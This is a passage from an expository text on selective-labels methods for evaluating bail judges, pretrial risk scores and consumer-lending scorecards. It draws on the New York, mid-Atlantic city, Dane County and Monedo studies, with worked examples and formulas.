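New York's judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing cases from the same court and period reduces the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Some of this gap could reflect a difference in risk, so Arnold and colleagues measure disparate impact, which they define as the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same Y\*. The term comes from US discrimination law, where a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with how well people did the work.

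Nobody can sort jailed defendants by Y\*, but average risk is enough to calculate the gap. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases from each group, and extrapolation has put average risk at 30% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 300 | 400 |
| Released, and committed misconduct | 150 (50% of 300) | 180 (45% of 400) |
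| Would not commit misconduct | 700 | 600 |
| Released, and did not | 630 (90% of 700) | 510 (85% of 600) |
| All releases | 780 (78%) | 690 (69%) |

The numbers of releases come from the court's files, and the 300, 400, 700 and 600 come from the extrapolated averages. The gap is nine points overall and five points among defendants with the same Y\*, so five points are disparate impact and the other four come from the difference in risk.

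In symbols, let $\mu_r$ be the average risk for race r. The two release rates are

$$P(D=1 \mid Y^*=1, r) = \frac{P(D=1, Y^*=1 \mid r)}{\mu_r}, \qquad P(D=1 \mid Y^*=0, r) = \frac{P(D=1, Y^*=0 \mid r)}{1-\mu_r}.$$

Arnold and colleagues take the white–Black gap in each rate and average the two gaps, weighting each by the share of all defendants with the corresponding value of Y\*.

With the local linear estimates, disparate impact accounts for 4.2 points of New York's 6.8-point gap in release rates, or 62%. With the other two shapes, it accounts for 5.4 points, or 79%. A cautious summary is therefore about two-thirds. By a rough calculation from citywide totals, judges released about 86% of white and 82% of Black defendants who would not have committed misconduct, and about 59% of white and 53% of Black defendants who would have.

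A more familiar approach, comparing defendants with similar charges and criminal records, can hide part of the disparity the researchers want to measure. Criminal records can themselves reflect a disparity, for instance if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. When Arnold and colleagues made this adjustment, their estimate fell by 17%.

Policing can also distort Y\* itself. If police are more likely to rearrest a Black defendant than a white defendant for the same conduct, the data overstate Black defendants' risk and the method understates disparate impact. Counting only missed court dates, which depend less on policing, gave similar results.

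The estimate alone does not show why the gap exists. Judges might demand a lower risk from Black defendants before releasing them, which economists call racial bias, or apply one standard to everyone but use race to predict risk, which they call statistical discrimination. Arnold and colleagues find evidence of both, but this finding is less secure than the estimate of the gap because it relies on a model that assumes a particular mathematical form for the private signals judges receive. The estimate of the gap needs no model of how judges decide.

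### How wrong would the line have to be?

A sensitivity analysis calculates how large a hidden difference would have to be to reverse a conclusion. Holding white defendants' average risk at 34.6%, Arnold and colleagues find that Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6%, rather than 43.6%, for disparate impact to disappear.

Given the citywide totals, that would require about 93% of jailed Black defendants to have committed misconduct if released, compared with 61% of jailed white defendants. Judges would need to be nearly always right when jailing Black defendants and much less accurate when jailing white ones. At the estimated 43.6%, the figure for jailed Black defendants is about 67%.

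The evidence of a disparity doesn't depend on the line, either. At a release rate of 80%, bounds calculated without assumptions about the remaining defendants put disparate impact between 2 and 9 percentage points. At 90%, the range narrows to 4 to 7 points. The adjustment for court and time is a weaker part of the analysis. When Arnold and colleagues let each judge's behaviour change over the years, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

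The same reasoning applies to an algorithm's accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a framework by Ashesh Rambachan and co-authors that bounds a model's performance under different limits on how private information affects selection.

### Could any motive explain a judge's decisions?

A judge's other priorities or private information could explain some departures from a model's risk ranking. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test that allows for both explanations. It checks for decisions that no private information could justify under any preferences in a stated class.

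The test assumes that a judge has a cut-off and releases people whose risk, given everything the judge knows, falls below it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, released defendants of any kind fail to appear at a rate no higher than the cut-off, and detained defendants of any kind would have failed at a rate no lower than it. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records of missed court dates, and half of them fail to appear. The judge also detains some people with clean records, of whom at most 40% would have failed. The cut-off would have to be at least 50% and at most 40%, which is impossible. The judge's private information about individuals can't resolve the contradiction, because the figures are averages over everyone the judge released in the first group and detained in the second.

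The contradiction disappears if the judge may use a different cut-off for each kind of record. The test therefore needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some recorded features affect only the judge's estimate of risk, not how much the judge minds each kind of error. Let $x_0$ be the features that may change the cut-off, such as race and age, and $x_1$ the rest. For every $x_0$, a judge with accurate beliefs must satisfy

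$$\max_{x_1} P(Y^*=1 \mid D=1, x_0, x_1) \;\le\; \min_{x_1} \overline{P}(Y^*=1 \mid D=0, x_0, x_1),$$

where $\overline{P}$ is the highest failure rate the data allow.

The data must also limit how high the detained defendants' failure rate could be. If all of them might have failed to appear, any judge could pass by claiming perfect foresight. In the invented court, Judge C's records show that average risk is at most 33.4%, and random assignment means this limit also applies to Judge A's defendants. For every hundred defendants, Judge A's releases account for 14 cases of misconduct, which leaves at most 19.4 among the 30 detained, a rate of at most 65%. This calculation uses the lenient judge's records without extrapolating beyond them.

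### Which New York judges failed the test

Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases, each with at least 5,000, using missed court dates as the outcome. Most combinations of charge, record and age contained only a few cases, so he used a model trained on other judges' releases to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, and looked for contradictions between the bands.

At least 20% of these 25 judges (five) made systematic prediction mistakes when the cut-off could vary with the defendant's race and age. The figure was 24% (six judges) when the cut-off could vary only with race, and 32% (eight judges) when it could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. These figures are corrected for testing many judges at once. Without that correction, about half of the judges would have failed the test. The 20% is a lower bound for this group because the available bounds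 can be too wide to reveal a judge's mistakes.

The judges who failed behaved as though risk varied less between the safest and riskiest bands than it did. For every one of them, the largest contradiction involved the two lowest or two highest bands. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that no judge failed when the test covered only the middle bands. Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that judges respond to noise outside the record, and Rambachan and Ludwig find that some also respond too little to information within it.

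A failed test could still mean that the exclusion restriction is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but the data omit. If a defendant's family situation makes a missed hearing more likely and also makes jail seem more harmful, a judge might release the defendant despite knowing the risk. The test could count that release as a prediction mistake.

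To check the limit on detained defendants' outcomes, the two researchers replaced it with a direct assumption about how much riskier detained defendants were than released ones with similar predicted risk. They tried multiples up to ten, and a large fraction of judges still failed across a range of values. They also repeated the test counting any missed court date or new arrest as misconduct, and at least 64% of judges failed. When the test allowed judges to weight missed court dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests separately, the figure returned to at least 20%.

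### Replacing judges on some cases or all of them

A judge who makes systematic mistakes may still have useful private information about other cases. Rambachan compared these judges with an algorithmic rule by adding up the harm from two errors, releasing people who miss court and detaining people who would have come. Each total is uncertain because no one can observe whether detained people would have come, so the comparison uses the worst case for both the rule and the judge.

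Letting the rule decide every case improved on the mistaken judges for most relative weights of needless detentions and missed court dates. But when a needless detention counted between 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as a missed court date, the rule did no better than these judges or did worse. At some weights, full automation reduced worst-case welfare by as much as 25%. It could also do worse than the judges who had passed the test.

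The results were better when the rule decided only the two lowest and two highest risk bands and left the middle to the judge. This deferral policy was no worse than the mistaken judges at any weight, and at some weights it improved worst-case welfare by 20%. Because these comparisons are of worst cases, they do not show the likely improvement. They support assigning cases according to where a judge's errors occur, rather than giving all cases to the judge or all to the model.

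However, if the rule detained everyone in the highest bands, the court could not repeat the test on new cases, because it would no longer observe the outcomes that had revealed the judges' mistakes.

### Training a model on several judges' records

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses the assigned judge as an instrumental variable to train a new model. This approach requires that judges be assigned at random, that they differ in leniency, and that a judge affect recorded misconduct only through the decision to release. The last condition would fail if a judge's manner frightened defendants into returning to court.

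Under a further assumption, the instrument gives a single estimate of risk for each combination of recorded features:

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY^*, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid X)},$$

where Z identifies the judge. With two judges, this is the difference in misconduct per case heard divided by the difference in release rates. Suppose all the defendants in the invented court have the same X. Moving from Judge A to Judge C raises misconduct from 14 to 23.4 cases per hundred and releases from 70 to 90, so the formula gives 9.4/20, or 47%.

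That answer is impossible, since Judge C's records show that average risk is at most 33.4%. The formula measured the risk of the additional people whom Judge C released, who are riskier than average. It gives the average risk of all defendants only if private information that changes how much a defendant's release depends on the judge is unrelated to the defendant's risk. This holds if X contains everything useful for predicting the outcome, or if private information changes the chance of release by the same amount whichever judge hears the case. Bail judges are unlikely to meet either condition, because stricter judges tend to detain more of the people who look risky to them.

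Without the extra assumption, the method uses the bounds that all the judges' records allow for each X and trains a classifier to minimise the largest error rate consistent with them. A range of 23.4% to 33.4% lies below 50%, so the classifier learns to predict no misconduct, and the example gets a fairly high weight of 0.53. For a range of 40% to 70%, predicting misconduct has the lower worst-case error because the range extends further above 50% than below it, but the weight is only 0.2 because the answer is less certain.

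The researchers tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known repayments, hiding some outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. The bounds version classified more accurately than the single-estimate version, even when the assumption behind the single estimate was true, probably because the formula divides by a covariance that can be small and hard to estimate. The advantage over training only on recorded outcomes grew as the simulated officers relied more on private information. The experiment did not include real loan officers or bail judges, whose private information may work differently.

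### Removing racial disparity from a risk score

A model that never sees race can still give Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same Y\*. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how to remove this gap from linear scores, which add up a defendant's features with fixed weights. If $\Gamma_k$ is the racial difference in feature k among people with the same Y\*, and $\beta_k$ is that feature's weight, the gap in scores is

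$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k.$$

Suppose Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same Y\*, and each conviction adds four points to the score. Convictions then contribute two points to the gap. The remedy is to subtract 0.5 from every Black defendant's conviction count before fitting the model, and to adjust every other feature in the same way. Any linear score then has no gap, because Black and white defendants with the same Y\* no longer differ on average in any feature.

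In a linear model, the adjustments can be calculated from the citywide average of Y\* and its citywide correlations with race and with each feature, without knowing Y\* for individual jailed defendants. Arnold and colleagues estimate these quantities by extending trends across New York judges to full release, as they did for average risk.

A conventional algorithm scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (about 8%) higher than white defendants with the same Y\*. The adjusted algorithm removed the gap and reduced mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 12.1%. Arnold and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to the correction for selective labels, so a court with complete outcomes would have no reason to expect the same gain. The fairness and accuracy results both depend on the extrapolation.

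The adjustment uses each defendant's race, which could expose a court to a claim of disparate treatment, the legal category that concerns intentional discrimination. Leaving the score unadjusted could instead expose the court to a disparate-impact claim. Having equal average scores at the same Y\* is only one definition of fairness, and the adjusted score will generally violate others.

### Testing whether a fairer rule exists

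A court or regulator may also want to know whether some other rule would be both fairer and more accurate than the current one. This question arises directly in US employment law, where a hiring practice with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. Liu and colleagues study the fairness–accuracy frontier, the set of results where no other rule can reduce one group's errors without increasing the other group's errors or being less fair.

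Selective labels make both the current rule's position and the frontier uncertain. The two can't be bounded separately, because an assumption about hidden outcomes that makes the current rule look bad also changes how good the alternatives look. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the current rule with the frontier under the same assumed outcomes, and repeat the comparison for every set of outcomes consistent with the data.

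They can do this without making assumptions about the hidden outcomes when accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness means that both groups receive each decision at the same rate. This fairness measure depends only on the decisions, so missing labels affect only accuracy. If the current yes-or-no rule is off the frontier under every possible set of hidden outcomes, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes were.

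For other measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues assume that outcomes are missing at random and that overlap holds. They use inverse probability weighting to estimate the frontier and test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In bail, this would again mean assuming that the judge has no relevant private information. Their October 2026 draft contains the proofs but does not yet apply the methods to real courts or lenders.

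## Judges who can override a risk score: a mid-Atlantic city and Dane County

Many US courts give judges a risk score but leave the decision to them. A judge who overrides the score may know something relevant that it leaves out, or may be replacing a good prediction with a worse one. The court can check an override against the outcome only when the judge releases the defendant.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied overrides of a pretrial risk tool that a large mid-Atlantic city has used since the mid-2000s. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. Their 2023 working paper gives the details, and the published article keeps its main results.

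The city's tool adds up points for age, criminal record and current charges, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A 6 on the arrest score, which about 16% of defendants receive, triggers a recommendation to detain. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing. Judges usually decide from a written report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. The report includes facts the tool doesn't use, such as whether the defendant is homeless.

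### Comparing at the judge's own release rate

A judge might override the score because it ranks defendants badly, or might accept the ranking but want to detain more people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues move the score's cut-off, much as contraction does, until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge. They then compare misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people released.

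Comparing the judge and the score at equal release rates also avoids having to decide how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed court date, because whichever releases fewer people who would commit misconduct also detains fewer who would have behaved well. Suppose each would release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but four fewer of the score's 80 would commit misconduct. Both detain 20 people, so the score detains four more who would commit misconduct and four fewer who would have behaved well.

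The difficulty is that the judge and the score would release different people. In an invented example:

| | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both release | 70 | 10 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 6 |
| Only the score releases | 10 | Hidden |
| Both detain | 10 | Hidden |

The judge's misconduct rate is 16/80, or 20%. The score's rate could be anywhere from 10/80 (12.5%) to 20/80 (25%), so the judge might do better or worse than the score. When Angelova and colleagues calculated bounds this way for the real judges, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

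The random assignment of judges narrows this down. The score releases everyone at or below a cut-off s, so its misconduct rate is the average risk of that group:

$$M(s) = P(Y^*=1 \mid \text{score} \le s).$$

To estimate it, the researchers take only the defendants who score at or below s and extend the line across judges to full release, as in the New York work on average risk. If the line put average risk at 15% for the 80 low-scoring defendants in the example, following the score would give a misconduct rate of 15%, and the judge's overrides would have added five percentage points.

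Angelova and colleagues repeat this for cut-offs that would release from just under 70% to 100% of defendants. They join the estimates with straight lines to read off the score's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate. The lower cut-offs require little or no extrapolation, because there is usually at least one judge who releases everyone with those scores.

### What the overrides did

At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

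The comparison with random release is the most surprising result and the least certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges who do worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The recorded outcomes alone provide some support for the result. In this city, misconduct among released defendants was about the same whatever the judge's release rate, but it should have been lower for stricter judges if they were detaining the riskier defendants.

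The estimates also imply, oddly, that the defendants judges detained were less risky than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, while the extended line gives an average risk of only 14.7% for all defendants. By a rough calculation, only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct if released. A curved version of the line gives an average of 13.5%, which implies about 2% for the detained and is hard to believe. But an average two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, would imply about 21%, meaning that judges detained somewhat riskier people than they released.

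The comparison with the score is less affected by this problem because it depends on average risk among lower-scoring defendants, most of whom judges released. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, used best and worst cases for everyone else, and still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the score.

According to the working paper, releasing everyone would produce a lower misconduct rate than the judges' current decisions. This holds for the rate among released defendants, but the number of incidents would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 for every 100 people arrested.

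### Could the judges have been pursuing something else?

By law, judges in this city can consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might care more about some kinds than others. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. They also split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the score.

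About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the score between the release rates of Black and white defendants with the same Y\*. But judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to have smaller gaps, so a trade-off between preventing misconduct and treating defendants equally doesn't explain the poor results.

Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges either. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For each additional percentage point by which the misconduct rate predicted from a judge's earlier cases exceeded the score's rate, the judge's rate in the later cases exceeded it by an additional 0.69 points on average.

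The city's tool is a simple points system, and the judges compare less well with a better algorithm. Gradient-boosted trees like those Kleinberg and colleagues used in New York would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and 95% of judges did worse than that model.

### What set the better judges apart

The researchers classified judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the score, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill label is generous, since it would include a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse than the score. As a group, though, the high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the score, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

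High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the score about equally often and gave similar weight to the features it uses, but they differed in how they used other information. High-skill judges did better than a model trained, like the predicted judge in New York, to imitate their decisions, so the other information they considered was helping, while low-skill judges did worse than the model trained to imitate theirs.

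Some of this extra information was in the written reports. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient than high-skill judges towards defendants with officially noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' release rate barely changed.

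Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict whether a judge was in the high-skill group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. In a survey that 28 judges answered, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

Better prediction may explain only part of the high-skill judges' advantage. Low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while high-skill judges more often required supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. If supervision prevents misconduct, some of the advantage comes from changing what defendants did rather than from choosing the right people to release. The comparison treats every kind of release as the same decision, so it can't separate these two effects.

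### A trial that randomised the score

The mid-Atlantic data include no cases that judges decided without the score, so they can't show whether providing it helped. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge would see a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, which cover about 40% of the cases enrolled.

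At a first hearing in Dane County, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail. Here D = 1 means a signature bond, and Y\* is what the person would do under one. Some people pay cash bail and go free, but their behaviour doesn't reveal Y\* because they have money at stake.

The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which predicts missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests from nine factors covering age and criminal history. A fixed formula combines these predictions with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

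### Knowing a difference without knowing either level

A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, which the court records. A judge can also err by setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, which nobody observes.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the second error between the two arms of the trial. Everyone who would behave well under a signature bond either gets one, and appears in the records as a release without misconduct, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. Let Z = 1 if the judge sees the score and Z = 0 if not. Then in each arm

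$$P(D=0, Y^*=0 \mid Z=z) = P(Y^*=0) - P(D=1, Y^*=0 \mid Z=z).$$

The left side is the share of people who get cash bail unnecessarily. The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance differences. Subtracting one arm from the other removes it:

$$P(D=0, Y^*=0 \mid Z=1) - P(D=0, Y^*=0 \mid Z=0) = P(D=1, Y^*=0 \mid Z=0) - P(D=1, Y^*=0 \mid Z=1).$$

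Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 60% | 55% |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 12% | 10% |
| Cash bail | 28% | 35% |

If 70% of all defendants would behave well under a signature bond, 10% of defendants get unnecessary cash bail without the score and 15% with it. If 80% would behave well, those shares are 20% and 25%. The court can't tell which assumption is right, but the difference is five percentage points in both cases.

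In this example, the score reduces mistaken signature bonds by two points and increases unnecessary cash bail by five points. If λ is the harm of one unnecessary cash bail relative to one mistaken signature bond, the change in total harm is −2 + 5λ, so the score increases total harm when λ is above 0.4.

This cancellation needs no assumption about what judges know, and it would work even if every judge were equally lenient. It does require that showing a judge the score affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. That would fail if the judge told a defendant about a high score and the warning changed the defendant's behaviour. It also requires that scores in earlier cases not affect later cases. A judge who learned from the scores how to assess risk might use that knowledge in cases without them, which would make the score look less useful than it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues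 used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

### Showing the score made little difference

Judges who saw the score agreed with its recommendation in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% for judges who didn't see it. They set cash bail about equally often, in 25.6% and 25.2% of cases respectively. Seeing the score made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to the overall error rate.

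The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but with about 945 cases in each arm, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of six or seven percentage points on the overall error rate.

A score can't improve decisions much if it rarely changes them. Recommendations have had larger effects elsewhere. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges risk less from a mistake when they can place some of the blame on a recommendation. If so, judges could follow a score without believing that it predicts better than they do.

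### What if the score decided alone?

No arm of the trial let the score decide by itself, so the cancellation argument doesn't apply. But the researchers know what the score would have recommended in every case. In Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), an earlier draft, the 943 cases without a visible score divide as follows:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
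|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the 510 and the 149 cases, the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation, so any errors are the same for both, even where the outcome is hidden. In the 195 cases, the court saw what happened after a signature bond and can tell whether the decision or the recommendation was right. Only the 89 cases are a problem, because the score recommended a signature bond, the judge did not give one, and nobody knows how it would have turned out.

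Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 195 were arrested again, the rate for the whole trial. The judge was then wrong about 49 of them and the score about 146, a difference of 97 errors. If all of the 89 would have behaved well, the score made 8 more errors than the judge across both groups. If none would have, it made 186 more.

The other arm helps narrow this range. The score recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail in 7.4% of cases where judges saw the score, compared with 9.4% where they did not. The two arms contain comparable defendants, so the tighter limits from one arm also apply to the other.

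With the real outcomes, following the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did. The difference in mistaken signature bonds was generally not significant. For new arrests, the judges were clearly better if λ, the weight of an unnecessary cash bail relative to a mistaken signature bond, is at least 1.78. Below that, the result was ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better at any λ between 0.01 and 100.

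The judges' advantage therefore depends partly on how much weight one gives to unnecessary cash bail, and partly on which outcome is measured. In the earlier draft, the score has a significantly higher overall error rate than the judges when the outcome is a new violent arrest. But only about 5% of defendants had one, so by that standard most cash bail is a mistake, and a rule that sets it more often will have a high error rate.

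Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open-weight language model, to make the same choice from the same inputs as the PSA. It too set much more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Llama 3 is an old model, and the test used a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

### When to show the score and when to follow it

The trial's data can also help design a deferral policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for two rules based on a defendant's PSA scores, one for when to show the recommendation to a judge and one for when the judge should simply follow it. They required each rule to change in only one direction as the scores rise, so the first could not, for example, show a recommendation at a score of 3, hide it at 4 and show it again at 5.

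The cancellation argument is enough to decide when to show the judge the recommendation, because that choice only requires comparing the two arms. Deciding when to follow the recommendation requires knowing how the score would perform alone, which the researchers could only bound. They therefore assumed the score performed as badly as the bounds allowed, and let it replace the judge only if it still did better. This favours the judge wherever the evidence is unclear. A county that started from automatic decisions and demanded the same standard of proof before bringing in a judge could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

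Both rules used the recommendation only for defendants who had fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, along with a warning flag for violence. The gains were small. Showing the recommendation only in those cases lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. Following it only in those cases improved the worst-case difference by 0.4 points.

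These calculations count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct under a signature bond, even if cash bail wouldn't stop them. Imai, Shin and colleagues argue in *Triage Score* (2026) that a decision-maker needs to consider what would happen under each option. They propose a score that can give different values to someone whom cash bail would deter and someone who would commit misconduct either way. When they applied it to the Dane County trial, they reached substantively different conclusions about which policies work best. But no one can observe the same person under both decisions, and according to the earlier Dane County draft, using both outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions than the draft's own method does.

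### Why do the two studies disagree about the algorithm?

In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the score. In Dane County, the score looked worse than the judges. The comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Algorithm's cut-off | Moved to match each judge's release rate | Left where the county set it |
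| Main outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Hidden outcomes | Estimated by extending trends across judges | Bounded |

The choice of outcome probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results, because the mid-Atlantic results were similar when only new arrests counted. Differences in the quality of the tools could explain it. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, and the tool predicted nearly as well as a much more complex model. Neither study tested the other's tool, so it is hard to know how much tool quality matters. Dane County's judges may also have been unusually good. If they resembled the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the two results would be compatible.

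The cut-off is the most likely explanation. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. A rule that sets cash bail more often will usually set more of it unnecessarily, even if it ranks defendants better than a judge does. The mid-Atlantic study was designed to remove this difference, so its results concern how well judges and the score rank people. Dane County's results depend on both the PSA's ranking and the county's cut-off. A county could respond to the trial by changing the cut-off instead of abandoning the score.

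The trial's data could be used to test a more lenient cut-off, since the bounds can be calculated for any rule, but the result would probably be less clear. If the score recommended cash bail for only 25% of defendants, it would recommend signature bonds for more of the people whose judges set cash bail, and those are the cases with hidden outcomes. In the arm where judges didn't see the score, this group might grow from 9% of cases to as much as 14%. With the same illustrative rearrest rate of one in four, the bounds would then be wide enough to include both a clear advantage for the score and a clear advantage for the judges.

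## Consumer lending: scoring and retraining on approved applicants

Many lenders decide small loan applications with a scorecard, a model that predicts each applicant's risk of default. Because the same rule decides every case, lenders can't use contraction or a trend line across judges, which both require comparing strict and lenient decision-makers. But a lender often knows exactly why an outcome is missing, because it has a record of the rule that refused the applicant. It can also approve some applicants at random and see who repays, whereas releasing defendants at random would be harder for a bail court to justify.

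Monedo, a financial technology company, did this with small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used those loans to measure how much a lender errs when it trains and tests scorecards only on applicants it approved.

### What the random loans revealed

The data cover 59,593 applications from 2013 to 2019. Monedo's scorecards approved 39,579 and refused 18,047, and the company approved the other 1,967 at random, without scoring them. Default (Y\* = 1) means falling at least three months behind on payments. Borrowers defaulted on 39% of the loans that the scorecards approved and 66% of those approved at random.

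These figures give a rough idea of the default rate that Monedo never saw. Kozodoi and colleagues put its usual approval rate at 20–40%. If 39% of approved applicants and 66% of all applicants default, then somewhere between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted. (The file probably leaves out many refusals. With only 18,047 of them, the overall default rate could not exceed 58%, even if every refused applicant would have defaulted.)

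Lenders commonly test a new scorecard on approved loans held out of its training data. Kozodoi and colleagues compared the results of such tests with the scorecard's performance on the random loans. One measure was AUROC, the probability that the scorecard assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen repayer (0.5 is chance). The true AUROC was about 0.80, and tests on approved loans were typically off by 0.12. Another measure was the default rate among applicants the scorecard would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%. The true rate was about 24%, and tests on approved loans were typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

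In a simulation with invented applicants, the error was much larger. The default rate estimated from approved loans was 1.4%, but the true rate was 21%. The old scorecard had already removed most of the risky applicants, so the test included few of the people a scorecard is mainly meant to identify.

### Automatic refusals and manual overrides

If a scorecard makes every decision and the lender keeps all the features it used, unrecorded information can't affect who gets a loan. Outcomes are then missing at random, unlike those in a bail court. But overlap fails, because nobody below the cut-off gets a loan. Past changes to the cut-off restore some overlap if the lender documented each version.

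Manual overrides break the missing-at-random assumption. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, even though the scorecard would approve them. Suppose the scorecard's data omit these judgments, and staff refuse the 50 applicants who have one out of 200 with the same good score. If 10% of the 150 approved applicants default and 40% of the 50 refused would have, the lender records a default rate of 10% for a group whose true rate is 17.5%.

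Overrides in the other direction can mislead even more. Suppose an employee approves a few applicants below the cut-off because they have a reassuring explanation for a missed payment. Those may be the only loans on record for people with low scores. An analyst who gives them extra weight to represent all low scorers, including those with no such explanation, will think low scorers are good borrowers.

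The assumption can also fail without any human involvement. If a new privacy law stops a lender from using a feature that an earlier scorecard relied on, the analyst no longer has a feature that influenced who got loans.

### Assigning outcomes to refused applicants

In lending, reject inference means using data on refused applicants, whose outcomes are hidden, to improve a scorecard. The crudest version labels all of these applicants as defaulters, while others make weaker assumptions.

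Reweighting uses only the approved loans but counts some more heavily, so that the weighted sample resembles all applicants. Like inverse probability weighting, it assumes overlap and outcomes missing at random.

A lender can use a score cut-off to assign an outcome to each refused applicant. It trains a model on approved loans, scores the refused applicants with it and labels those above a chosen risk as defaulters. This assumes that the model works on people unlike those it was trained on. It also discards the uncertainty in the scores. If 100 refused applicants each have a 60% predicted risk of default, a cut-off below 60% labels all 100 as defaulters, although the expected number of defaults is 60.

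Parceling sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and labels a share of each band as defaulters. For example, if 20% of approved applicants in a band defaulted, the lender might assume a 30% rate for the refused ones and randomly label 30 of every 100 as defaulters. The higher rate can account for private information, but only if the lender chooses the right increase, which it can't determine from its own records.

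The economist James Heckman's 1979 correction tries to estimate the effect of private information. It uses one equation for the decision and another for the outcome. In a version for yes-or-no outcomes,

$$D=1 \text{ if } a^\top X+v>0, \qquad Y^*=1 \text{ if } b^\top X+w>0,$$

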